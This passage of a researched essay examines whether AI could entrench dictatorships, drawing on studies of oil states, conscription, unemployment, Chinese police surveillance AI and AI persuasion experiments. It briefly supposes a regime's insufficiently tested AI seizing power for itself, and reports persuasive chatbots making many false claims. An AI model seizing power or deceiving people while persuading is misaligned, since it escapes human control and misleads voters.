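New technology has sometimes undermined rulers by spreading new values, as when the printing press helped spread Protestantism. Finnveden and colleagues think a regime that already dominated the world could survive such changes, because no invention would give a weak opponent enough of an advantage. A regime with strong rivals could not count on this. Even with AGI, it would still be exposed to foreign invasion, since its enemies could have AI too.

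### Whether the ruler would know what was happening

AGI might worsen an old weakness of dictatorship. People in totalitarian regimes are afraid to report bad news because, as Caplan explains, a warning can look like disloyalty. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler planned to invade the Soviet Union.

The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that autocrats who rely on AI may be misled by their own data. Suppose an AI system measures public opinion from messages that people know the police can read. People praise the government, the system reports that they are content, and the ruler keeps an unpopular policy. The police arrest the few who complain, so the next set of messages is even more favourable.

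Dictators are easier to mislead about some things than others, and AI would help most with facts that machines can check directly. During Mao's Great Leap Forward, local officials exaggerated their harvests, and about 30 million people died in the famine. An AI system with satellite images could have estimated the harvests without asking the officials. Satellites can't show what people want, though. Goldstein and Salib argue that even advanced AI might struggle to plan an economy, because some of the information it needs emerges only when people choose between goods at real prices. A dictatorship can avoid much of this problem by keeping markets, as China does.

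The danger that Farrell, Newman and Wallace identify is serious for the people who live under such a regime, but may be less serious for its rulers. Mao stayed in power through the famine. Hitler's declaration of war on the United States was fatal to his regime because the United States was strong enough to help defeat it.

### Whether openness could become a weakness

The political scientist Ian Bremmer thinks data will strengthen autocrats. In the Oman Observer's *Can democracy survive AI?* (2025), he returns to a J-shaped curve he drew two decades ago to relate a country's openness to its stability. On this curve, fully closed countries are fairly stable, partly open ones are the most likely to break down, and fully open ones are the most stable. A dictatorship that begins to open up therefore enters a dangerous period, as the Soviet Union did under Gorbachev.

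Bremmer argues that technology changes the J curve. The early internet helped citizens organise and favoured open countries, but power later moved to the governments and companies with the most data. He expects AI to make the most closed and the most open societies more fragile at first, which would flatten the J into a shallow U. As the technology improves and fewer people control the best models, he thinks the curve could become a reversed J, with closed countries the most stable. Transparency and checks and balances could then become liabilities because they slow a government down during rapid change.

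If he is right, a partly open country in a crisis would gain more stability by closing than by becoming a full democracy. But he hasn't measured the curve, so this is a prediction about how AI will affect it. His view of data is also compatible with the warning from Farrell, Newman and Wallace. Phone records can help the police find the organisers of a protest even if the ruler can't learn from them why people are angry. A regime with that kind of information could be good at staying in power while governing badly.

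Bremmer hopes that open-source models, which anyone can run and adapt, will overtake closed ones. In the longer version of his essay in the Nepali Times, he describes Taiwanese engineers and activists building such a model on top of China's DeepSeek. He concedes that this approach could also make AI easier to use for harm.

### Rival states and the need for dominance

The claim that a regime could last for millions of years depends on the regime already having uncontested military and economic dominance. *What is lock-in?* reports that Riedel even included a single highest authority in his definition of lock-in. Goldstein and Salib object that no institution in history has had such dominance. They think the important question is how such an institution could emerge, and that elections, the separation of powers and individual rights all help to prevent it. They see no obvious way for AGI to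 produce one if AGI is developed in liberal democracies.

Finnveden and colleagues point out that world government has been technologically possible only for a short time, so its absence is weak evidence about the future. An intelligence explosion might also give one country a long lead. RAND, an American research institute, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that turns into lasting dominance. Caplan, however, thought a country was very unlikely to keep an AI breakthrough to itself for long enough, because modern communications would spread it.

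A regime without dominance would also find it harder to make its AI loyal. Finnveden and colleagues think AI can probably be made loyal, partly because a dominant regime could ban all other AI and then test its own for as long as it liked. A regime with rivals would need AI as capable as theirs, and might have to use it before anyone could be sure it was loyal. If the AI then took power for itself, the dictatorship would end, but its citizens would still not be free.

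However, rivals don't always bring a dictatorship down. North Korea, founded in 1948 with Soviet help, has outlived the Soviet Union, even though South Korea is far richer. It now has nuclear weapons, which make an invasion extremely dangerous. Goldstein and Salib's objection is therefore strong against a permanent dictatorship, but much weaker against one that outlasts everyone now living under it.

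Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. His estimate was 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't decrease and 25% if it drops to one, which implies that he gave world government itself a chance of at most 20%. With cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality, his estimate was 3% if parents control its use and 10% if governments regulate it extensively. These are all guesses, made long before modern AI. He seems to have thought the survival of independent countries mattered far more than who controlled genetic screening.

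## What history shows about states that did not need their citizens

No state has ever managed entirely without its citizens, but some could do without one of the things citizens provide. Oil exporters need little tax from their citizens, modern armies need few conscripts, and employers in a depression have no use for millions of workers. If rulers answer only to the people they depend on, citizens should have lost influence in all these cases.

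### Oil and the chance of democracy

Specialists on the Middle East had long suspected that oil kept the region's monarchs and dictators in power. They couldn't easily test this, because nearly every government there was authoritarian. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested the idea more widely, using data from 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He related each country's fuel exports, as a share of its GDP, to its score five years later on a democracy scale from 0 to 10. He allowed for its earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

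Ross estimates that oil lowered the score of a country as reliant on it as Nigeria or Kuwait in 1995 by about 1.5 points. The harm was greatest in poor countries. Ross imagines a country of 20 million people that finds a field producing $10 billion of oil a year. If its income was $800 per person before the discovery, the model predicts a loss of 0.93 points after five years. If its income was $8,000, the predicted loss is only 0.16 points. Exports of food and other crops, which employ many people and bring the state little money, did not have this effect.

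Ross then looked for reasons for oil's effect on democracy. Countries that raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. In separate tests, allowing for government spending reduced it by 7% and allowing for military spending by 6%, so each test left most of the effect unexplained. The tax result fits Tilly's argument that rulers had to bargain with the people they taxed, but the link between taxes and democracy disappeared when Ross looked two or three years after a tax rise instead of one. He also cites John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist who found that heavy taxes in the region had caused revolts but hardly any pressure for democracy.

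These estimates rest mainly on comparisons between countries, which may differ for reasons that predate the discovery of oil. When Ross controlled for whether a country was on the Arabian Peninsula, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 60%, though it remained statistically significant. When he compared each country only with its own average over the period, the effect was no longer significant.

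### Why following one country gave a different answer

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo focused on that weakness in their 2011 challenge. They argued that if oil harms democracy, a country should become less democratic as its oil income grows. Using data going back to 1800, they followed 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. Only eight tended to become less democratic as resource income rose, while 19 tended to become more democratic and the other 26 showed no clear pattern. Tests on 163 countries showed no harm from oil either.

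Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. Their first objection was that comparing a country only with its own past ignores how other countries changed. Suppose two dictatorships both score 30 out of 100 for democracy in 1975, and only one has oil. By 2000 the oil country scores 40 and the other scores 60. Anyone who followed only the oil country would conclude that oil had done no harm, although the country had fallen 20 points behind. On average, oil states became more democratic after the mid-1970s, but less so than other states did.

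In their larger tests, Haber and Menaldo did include countries without oil, but they assumed that oil had the same effect throughout two centuries. No country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies also kept most of the profits. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced the companies to accept new contracts. Andersen and Ross cite an estimate that expropriation raised governments' share of oil profits from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

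Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate, about 1.7% a year. Between 1981 and 2002, the rate rose to 3.7% for countries without oil but stayed close to its earlier level, at 1.6%, for countries with it. If those rates held for twenty years, a dictatorship without oil would have a 53% chance of becoming a democracy, and one with oil would have a 27% chance. For countries with more than $500 of oil income per person, the rate was 0.74% a year, or a 14% chance over twenty years.

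The effect also appeared when Andersen and Ross compared each country with its own average and removed worldwide trends, so permanent differences such as geography can't explain it. Its size is much less certain. A rise in oil income of about $2,600 per person lowered a country's democracy score over five years by 1 point out of 100 if they dated the change to 1980, and by 4.7 points if they dated it to 1984. Even among oil producers after 1984, oil explained only about 3% of the variation in democracy scores. They also admit they can't prove nationalisation was the cause, and oil prices rose sharply in the same decade.

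If they are right about the cause, who collects the income matters as much as how large it is. Oil gave dictators little protection while foreign companies kept the profits. A dictatorship that owned its AI, or could take most of the profits, would resemble the oil states of the 1980s more than one that rented AI from a Californian company would. That would be true even if the income came from within the country and so fell outside Beblawi's definition of a rentier state.

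The finding is much less alarming for countries that are already democracies. Andersen and Ross note that, in other studies, oil helps autocracies avoid becoming democratic but has no average effect on democracies. In a later review, written after hundreds of studies, Ross (2015) saw robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes last longer. Schmoll and Swenson report in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* that researchers still disagree about whether a general curse exists, but that there is substantial evidence of oil stabilising authoritarian rule.

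Latin America is an exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* summarises the political scientist Thad Dunning's finding that the region's oil-rich dictatorships were more likely to become democracies than those without oil. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rich resist democracy because they fear high taxes. Dunning's explanation is that oil eases this fear, because the majority has less need to tax the rich if oil pays for schools and pensions. AI revenue could help in the same way only if it didn't come from the rich. Landowners might accept elections more easily if voters could tax a foreign AI company, but an elite that owned the AI would have more to lose from democracy than before.

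### What was in place when the money arrived

If oil protects whatever regime receives it, its effect should depend on the kind of regime already in place. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* compares each of 12 countries with an artificial twin, a weighted mixture of countries that were similar before the country's oil shock but had no shock themselves. Most became less democratic than their twins in the long run, but countries that had already been very democratic did not. Bergougui and Murshed (2020), who studied 100 developing countries between 1935 and 2014, likewise found evidence that oil harms democracy when they ignored countries' earlier institutions.

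Norway is the best-known success. Norwegian men and women had both been able to vote for more than half a century when drillers found a giant oil field in the Norwegian North Sea in 1969. Parliament set up a state oil company in 1972 and an oil fund in 1990. Since 2001, governments have followed a rule that they should normally spend only the fund's expected return, which they now estimate at 3% a year.

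The rule has kept the Norwegian state dependent on its citizens, since most of its revenue still comes from people who work, shop and run businesses. Norway therefore shows that a strong democracy can handle a large income from oil, but not whether Norwegian democracy would survive if the government needed no tax from Norwegians.

Kuwait is closer to that situation. Before oil money, the ruling family relied on merchants who traded and financed pearl diving. In 1938 the merchants pressed the emir into accepting an elected council, which he dissolved within months. Ross cites research by Jill Crystal, who found that oil later made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to their merchants. Kuwait's elected parliament, which dates from 1963, has sometimes forced ministers out, but it can't replace the emir. Emirs suspended it in 1976, 1986 and 2024.

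The second suspension ended after Iraq invaded in 1990. The emir fled to Saudi Arabia and still had access to billions of dollars in foreign investments, but he needed Kuwaitis to stand by him and an American-led army to recover the country. At a meeting in Jeddah that October, his government promised the opposition it would restore the constitution, and Kuwaitis elected a new parliament in 1992. This fits the theory that rulers concede power when they need people. The later suspension is consistent with the warning that such concessions may not last.

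Kuwait has looked after its citizens without giving them much power. According to *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll, 2026), 80–90% of Kuwaiti or Emirati citizens have public-sector jobs. Foreigners, who can't vote and whom the state can deport, do most of the work in private companies. Kuwait still needs a large workforce, but it doesn't have to answer to most of it, because work gives people political power only if they can stop working without losing the right to stay.

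The comparison can't isolate the effect of institutions, because Norway was also richer, more industrial and surrounded by democracies. Guyana is a newer case that falls between the two. ExxonMobil found vast oil deposits off its coast in 2015, when the country was a fragile democracy divided between parties that mostly represent people of Indian and African descent. Production began in late 2019, and the national budget more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2025.

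Guyana's government lost a confidence vote in December 2018 and delayed the required election for over a year. After it lost that election in March 2020, its allies altered the count, and the president conceded only after five months. Swenson and Schmoll trace the crisis to ethnic distrust and to a system that gives the whole presidency to the largest party. Most of the 11 politicians, officials, diplomats and experts they interviewed thought oil had given the government no more than an extra reason to cling to office. The party that refused to leave had also rigged elections decades before anyone found oil.

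They found little sign of the usual mechanisms either. Police spending had grown more slowly than the total budget, and public employment had risen only from 22% to 23% of the workforce. But the employment data end in early 2021, little more than a year after production began, which is too early to rule out the Kuwaiti pattern.

Guyana's experience suggests that a national fund may not protect AI revenue from politicians. A 2019 law strictly limited what the government could take from the country's oil fund. A new government rewrote the law in 2021 to raise the limits, then raised them again in 2024. Swenson and Schmoll quote an earlier study's conclusion that such funds "may work only when they are not needed". But voters had reasons to want more spending. By 2021 the oil companies had received about 85% of the revenue from their project, and anger over the contract helped a new populist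 party finish second in the 2025 election.

Oil states have also always needed some loyal workers and soldiers. The shah of Iran spent much of his country's oil income on his armed forces. In late 1978, oil workers went on strike and exports almost stopped. In February 1979, the army's commanders declared themselves neutral, and his regime fell within hours. AI that ran the oil fields and robots that guarded the palace would have removed the danger of a strike and of an army that refused to defend him.

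Oil states also have reason for restraint because they sell much of their oil to democracies, and many rely on democracies for protection. When Guyana's president refused to leave office in 2020, the United States, Britain, Canada and Caribbean governments pressed him to step down, and the Caribbean Court of Justice ruled against his side. A state whose machines produced most of what it needed at home would be harder to influence in this way.

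### Armies that needed everyone

The economists Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni have turned Tilly's argument about war into a formal model. An elite facing a foreign enemy wants its subjects to fight hard, but they have little reason to risk their lives for a country whose wealth belongs to someone else. The elite can't credibly promise to share the wealth later, so it gives its subjects the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson's model has the same commitment problem, but the threat in it is revolution.

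Sweden fits well with the theory that states give the vote to men they need as soldiers. It introduced general conscription in 1901, campaigners demanded "one man, one vote, one rifle", and in 1909 parliament gave most men the vote. But Russia's rulers could conscript peasants by force without offering them anything in return. They made men of every class liable for service in 1874, and the country had no elected national parliament until after the revolution of 1905.

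A further difficulty is that democratic ideas might have produced both mass armies and wider voting rights. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) examines 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. It finds little evidence that the French Revolution, often seen as the origin of the citizen army, was a turning point in the size of armies. Armies grew much larger when railways could carry and supply them, and large armies became less useful in the late twentieth century, when missiles could hit distant targets precisely. Rulers' need for soldiers depended largely on technology, which is the main premise of the argument that AI could end that need.

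The evidence that mass armies changed taxation is more direct. In *The Conscription of Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage argue that mobilisation led people to demand higher taxes on the rich, so that they shared the burden of war more fairly with the poor families whose sons were conscripted. FEE, an American free-market foundation, reports in a review of their later book that they catalogued the arguments about income tax in the British Parliament before and during the First World War and found that the rhetoric changed.

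Juliana Londoño Vélez reached a similar conclusion from the top income tax rates of many OECD countries, in work summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015). She attributes progressive income tax to war rather than democracy. She counts a war as a mass mobilisation if more than 2% of the population served. The United States now has about 1.3 million people on active duty, or 0.4% of its population, so it would need about five times as many to reach her threshold.

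Citizens kept their rights after conscription ended, which suggests that armies' need for soldiers was not the only reason they had them. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1972, and neither country took away anyone's vote as a result. In 1971, during the Vietnam War, Americans lowered the voting age from 21 to 18, partly because the state was sending 18-year-olds to fight. They have kept that voting age since the draft ended two years later.

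Taxes on the rich fell, but the timing doesn't closely match the end of conscription. The top rate of American income tax fell from 91% to 70% in the mid-1960s, while the draft was still running, and reached 28% in 1988. In Britain the top rate on earnings was still 83% in the late 1970s, nearly two decades after the last call-up, before Margaret Thatcher's government cut it to 40%. Wartime arguments for taxing the rich may have faded slowly, but governments also had other reasons for the cuts, such as the fear that money would move abroad.

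This suggests that political rights can outlast the need that helped to create them, whereas policies that depend on a continuing majority are less secure. But this was a mild test, because the British and American governments still needed young men as workers and taxpayers after they stopped needing most of them as soldiers. The need for soldiers can also return. Lithuania, Sweden and Latvia have all brought back conscription since 2015 because they fear Russia.

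### Mass unemployment in the 1930s and after 2010

Germany is the usual example of a democracy that unemployment destroyed. In early 1932 about six million Germans were registered as unemployed, and in July the Nazis became the largest party with 37% of the vote, up from less than 3% in 1928. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933.

But unemployed workers tended to turn to the Communists, Gary King and colleagues found in a 2008 analysis of the election results. The Nazis gained more from people whom the depression had hurt but who were unlikely to lose a job, such as shopkeepers and small farmers. The Nazi vote fell to 33% in November 1932, when more than five million people were still out of work. Hitler never won a majority in a free election. President Paul von Hindenburg appointed him chancellor after conservative politicians advised that they could control him. By then, chancellors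 had been governing by emergency decree for about two and a half years.

Other democracies survived unemployment that was almost as bad. About 44% of trade union members in Germany were out of work in 1932, and the figure reached about a third in Denmark and Norway. In the United States, about a quarter of the whole labour force had no job in 1933. On 30 January 1933, the day Hitler took office, Danish party leaders agreed a deal that combined help for farmers with welfare reform. In a 2013 study of interwar elections in many countries, Alan de Bromhead, Barry Eichengreen and Kevin O'Rourke found that the depression increased votes for anti-democratic far-right parties most in countries where democracy was young, where such parties already existed and could easily win seats, and where governments let the slump continue.

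Southern Europe faced a similar test after the financial crisis. In 2013 unemployment reached about 27% in Greece and 26% in Spain, and more than half of the young people looking for work there couldn't find it. Greek voters deserted the socialist party that had governed for much of the previous three decades, and a neo-Nazi party, Golden Dawn, won about 7% in 2012. Yet governments that lost elections left office, the army stayed out of politics, and in 2020 a court convicted Golden Dawn's leaders of running a criminal organisation. Democracy was less than forty years old in both countries when the crisis began, so a long democratic tradition can't be the whole explanation. Both countries also had pensions and benefits and, unlike Germany in 1932, belonged to the European Union.

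High unemployment therefore endangers a democracy but does not necessarily end it, and the government's response can greatly affect whether it survives. Still, high unemployment is a poor guide to what would happen after the arrival of AGI. Even in Greece, nearly three quarters of the labour force had work, and employers later rehired many of the others. No established rich democracy has ever lost its need for labour, and those that survived the 1930s and the 2010s never had to decide what to do with a majority whom no employer would want again.

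Greece also showed what can happen when an elected government depends on money from someone other than its taxpayers. In July 2015, 61% of voters rejected the terms that European governments and the International Monetary Fund had set for further loans. The banks had already closed to prevent a run, and the government had no other lender. Eight days later it accepted terms that were at least as harsh. The vote was free and honestly counted, but the creditors had more influence on this question than the voters. A government that depended on payments from a few AI companies could end up in a similar position, as Dorrell and Carvalho fear, without any change to its constitution.

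## What surveillance AI has done in autocracies so far

Even the richest oil states needed people to find the regime's opponents. Chinese police now use AI for part of that work, mostly facial recognition software for video. They buy much of it through public contracts, so economists can study what prompts the purchases and what happens to protest afterwards.

### Unrest and police purchases in China

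For *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues searched almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for deals with 7,837 companies that make facial recognition AI. They found 28,023 contracts with police forces and other security agencies. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people. To measure unrest, they used GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports. It lists 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020.

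They then compared each prefecture, an area usually made up of a city and its surroundings, from one quarter to the next. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, or about 18 events, the police bought about 0.7 more AI contracts in the following quarter (0.20 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

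But something else, such as a local economic shock, could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to rule this out. Suppose people in two cities are equally angry, but a thunderstorm keeps them indoors in one while they protest in the other. If the police in the second city then buy more AI than the police in the first, the cities' economies are unlikely to be the reason, because local economies don't affect where storms occur.

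An algorithm chose the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather measures and their combinations. One was thunder on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. Weather alone predicted unrest poorly, because people without a grievance don't protest just because the day is dry. With this method, the estimated effect of unrest on purchases rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. But the result depends on how the method randomly splits the data. The median estimate across 100 splits, 0.24 standard deviations or about 0.8 extra contracts, is probably a better guide.

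### Whether the purchases reduced unrest

Police buy the most AI where they expect trouble, so comparing unrest in places with more and less AI would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues instead asked if weather that favours unrest sets off less unrest where the police already own more AI.

Police AI reduced the unrest associated with weather that favours protest. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, a one-standard-deviation shift towards such weather added about 17 events of unrest over three months. Where the police had one standard deviation more AI, the same shift added about 13. A similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras reduced the effect of the weather by more than half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, presumably because people still had to watch the video.

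AI seems to have helped the police mainly when conditions favoured unrest, so these figures don't mean that it reduced unrest as a whole by a quarter. In average weather, one standard deviation more AI was associated with only about 0.15 fewer events per quarter, out of an average of 2.4, and this link faded once Beraja and colleagues allowed for population. The result for conditions that favoured unrest is only moderately certain, because it fell just short of the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance in two of the four versions of the test.

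The police couldn't control the weather, but they did choose how much AI to buy, and forces that bought a lot may also have been better run or more ruthless. Beraja and colleagues checked for this in several ways. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect on unrest, so the result probably doesn't just reflect efficient local government. Accounting for police recruitment also hardly changed the result. But the researchers couldn't observe everything else that police worried about unrest might do, such as recruiting informers.

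Police forces also hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and a larger share of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is a small sign that AI can replace some of the people a regime needs for repression. But the police still needed officers to make arrests, and none of these systems could have replaced the Romanian soldiers who stopped firing on protesters in 1989.

### How repression helped the companies

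Beraja and colleagues found that political repression helped Chinese companies develop facial recognition, even though autocracies have often struggled to innovate, partly because entrepreneurs fear that the state will seize what they build. If AI made that problem worse, dictatorships might fall behind democracies.

One study covered companies that won their first police contract in a prefecture where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. Over the next two years, these companies produced about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers, such as shops. A likely reason for the increase is that the contracts gave companies access to police video and identity records to train their software on.

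Any large government contract might help a company, so Beraja and colleagues also compared these companies with others whose first contract, in an area with as much unrest, came from a government body other than the police. The police contracts still led to about 10 more products. When the researchers adjusted for the size of the company and the contract, the difference fell to about 4 products and was no longer statistically significant, though it remained significant when they used the weather to predict unrest. Companies without contracts didn't seem to suffer.

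The police contracts also roughly tripled the chance that a company would start exporting, but only about 1% of the companies that won them had exported anything by 2021.

These results suggest a cycle in which unrest leads the police to buy AI, the purchases improve the AI, and better AI makes unrest easier to control. There is some evidence for each step, but the study covers only a few years. Beraja and colleagues say they don't think AI is the main reason for China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its AI innovation.

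### More arrests and fewer public services

Drago and Laine predict that governments will spend less on people they no longer need or fear. The closest evidence on fear is Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2020), a study of Chinese surveillance before modern AI.

Xu starts from the fact that people in a dictatorship hide their opinions, so a ruler can't tell committed opponents from the mildly dissatisfied and arrest only the committed ones. The ruler can instead spend money on welfare and other public services, which satisfies the mildly dissatisfied and leaves the committed opponents too few to mount a serious protest. If surveillance identifies the committed opponents, they become easier to arrest, and the ruler has less reason to keep everyone else content.

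To test this, Xu used the Golden Shield Project, a national surveillance system that China's Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a watch list booked a train to Beijing to complain to the central government, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey.

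About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Public security spending afterwards rose 11.6% more in counties that had the system than in those still waiting for it. The central government paid for most of the system, so installation costs alone don't explain the difference. If past spending influenced which places finished first, the true effect could be as low as 3.6%. A third method, which matched counties with similar earlier trends, gave an estimate of 6.9%.

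Xu also studied a second phase, which added street cameras in about 660 pilot counties between 2008 and 2012. For this phase he used data on 4,531 detentions from a list of political prisoners kept by a US congressional commission. He found that surveillance increased arrests of activists and reduced spending on welfare, farming and other public services.

This supports the view that citizens lose more than their privacy when a government can identify its opponents. But the spending figures end in 2007, only two years after the first phase was finished. The early system relied on databases and keyword searches. The security budget also paid for ordinary policing, and prefectures that finished early may have had unusually ambitious police chiefs.

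Xu limits his theory to stable dictatorships without large incomes from natural resources, because governments short of money have to choose between spending on police and spending on public services. A dictatorship with AGI might be rich enough to pay for both.

### Who buys surveillance AI abroad

Other governments can import these systems from China instead of developing their own. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021, drawn mostly from company announcements and news reports. China was the largest exporter, with 250 deals, and the United States was second with 215.

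They divided the 100 largest economies into mature democracies and a second group of autocracies and weak democracies.

| Average per country, 2008–2021 | Mature democracies | Autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| All surveillance AI deals | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| Deals with Chinese companies | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Deals with American companies | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies bought more than twice as much surveillance AI in total, partly because they are richer. But after adjusting for wealth and distance, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, relative to its sales of other advanced technologies. American companies showed no such tendency. Three of the 23 American companies in the data, including Microsoft, had restricted some sales, but American sales did not favor autocracies any more before the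 first of those restrictions in 2018 than after it.

Autocracies and weak democracies were 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in a year when unrest rose by one standard deviation. Their purchases had not been rising before the unrest. Sales of Chinese weapons also rose with unrest, but sales of other advanced Chinese technologies did not. These governments seem to have been buying several tools of repression at once.

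The evidence that the imports weakened democracy is much less convincing. Election quality fell more in autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese AI during unrest. But it fell by about the same amount in those that bought American AI during unrest, though that estimate was less precise. Beraja and colleagues think governments that were already tightening control may have both bought the AI and manipulated the elections.

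Among these countries, only 1 of the 21 that had imported the most Chinese AI during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the other 23. With so few cases, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in that direction about 11% of the time.

### Surveillance by elected governments

Mature democracies did not buy more Chinese surveillance AI when they had more unrest, and Beraja and colleagues found no clear decline in the quality of their elections when they did buy it. The researchers suggest that the technology's effects depend on a country's institutions. However, they measured how elections were conducted, so they could have missed harm to privacy or to people's willingness to protest.

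Elected governments have also used this technology against crowds. In March 2020 India's home minister told parliament that police had used facial recognition to identify more than 1,100 people involved in riots in Delhi. The same tool could identify people at a peaceful march.

Unlike autocracies, many democracies have courts and legislatures that can restrict surveillance after the public finds out about it. Xu gives the example of Edward Snowden, a former contractor who revealed secret American surveillance in 2013. Two years later, Congress curtailed the government's collection of phone records. In Britain, the Court of Appeal ruled in August 2020 that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much freedom to decide whom to look for and where. The police later resumed using it under new rules.

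These checks depended on a leak, a lawsuit and several years of argument. They could fail if a government built a surveillance system before the courts could respond, or if AI replaced the contractors and officials who might reveal it.

### From faces to words

Facial recognition can identify people who attended a protest, and language models could also search for people who might organise the next one. Keyword searches in the Golden Shield miss many posts because Chinese internet users have long used puns and code words to get past censors. A language model can often work out what such a post means.

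Some evidence suggests that people working for the Chinese authorities have tried using language models to help monitor online posts. In March 2025, the news site TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese dataset with 133,000 examples of posts for a language model to check for sensitive content. The examples included complaints about corrupt police and rural poverty. In February 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts that had used ChatGPT to help develop a tool for monitoring social media. The users claimed that the tool sent reports about protests in Western countries to the Chinese authorities.

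Both cases show that people intended to use language models for surveillance, but not how well the models worked. No study has yet measured how such models affect protest as carefully as Beraja and colleagues measured the effect of facial recognition.

### Less protest and a more stable regime

Democracy has declined in many countries while surveillance AI has spread. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that rates political systems, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024, the first time in more than twenty years that autocracies had outnumbered democracies. Freedom House, an American organisation, reported that global freedom declined that year for the nineteenth year in a row, with 60 countries becoming less free and 34 becoming freer.

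Neither organisation's figures isolate the effect of AI. The decline Freedom House describes began in 2006, several years before police could buy accurate facial recognition, so AI can't have started it. Elected leaders have often weakened courts and newspapers without advanced technology.

Even where AI reduces protest, the regime may not be much safer. Svolik found that insiders have removed far more dictators than popular uprisings have. Cameras in public squares don't protect a ruler from his own colleagues, although he could also use AI to watch them.

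A lack of protest can also hide discontent. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees and 189,000 informers for a population of about 16 million. The regime still collapsed within weeks once large crowds formed and the security forces held back. AI could do much of the informers' work, but it wouldn't necessarily make people more loyal. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, argue that people's reactions depend on how intrusive surveillance is and on whether they know the state intends to use it to control them.

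Surveillance did not prevent China's protests of November 2022, but it made taking part more dangerous afterwards. Crowds in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities demonstrated against strict covid rules, and some people called for Xi Jinping to resign. The police traced participants through their phones and detained some of them. Within weeks the government abandoned most of the rules, but the protests may not have been decisive, because the economic cost of the rules and the spread of the virus were also reasons for the change.

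## Experiments on AI persuasion, obedience and deliberation

If AI could change people's opinions, whoever controlled it might win elections without rigging them and have fewer opponents to arrest. Researchers can test AI persuasion more cleanly than the effect of police cameras, because they can randomly assign people to talk to a persuasive model. They have also tested whether models refuse harmful orders and whether AI can help citizens agree.

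### How much one conversation changes an opinion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), the largest study, assigned 76,977 British adults to conversations with 19 AI models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked to a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. On average, the conversations moved opinion 9.4 points further than no persuasive conversation did. For the one model with a follow-up, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

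Models told to give facts and evidence moved opinion the most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models that appealed to people's moral values moved opinion by less than 8.3 points. Using information about the individual participant added less than one point, which weakens the common fear that AI would win people over by exploiting each voter's particular weaknesses.

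Many of the facts were wrong. For one version of GPT-4o, 78% of claims were accurate under other instructions, but only 62% were when it was told to use facts. The errors don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, because a model told to make things up did no better. David Rand, who worked on the study, suggests in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model asked for many facts eventually runs out of good ones. Hackenburg and his co-authors estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 26.5 points if they initially disagreed, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

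Opinions of well-known candidates are harder to change. Hause Lin and colleagues ran experiments before three national elections and published them in *Nature* in 2025. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that 2,306 Americans talked to a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025) that the conversations moved support by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of that shift remained after a month. They put the effect of ordinary political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. But the conversations rarely changed how people planned to vote.

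Science News reports that in similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, models moved people about 10 points towards the candidate they liked less. The effect was also at least 10 points for a Massachusetts ballot proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. AI may therefore have most influence where voters know little about the choice, as they often do in local elections and referendums. In all three countries, the models arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims, although the researchers had told every model to stick to facts.

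### AI against debating champions and canvassers

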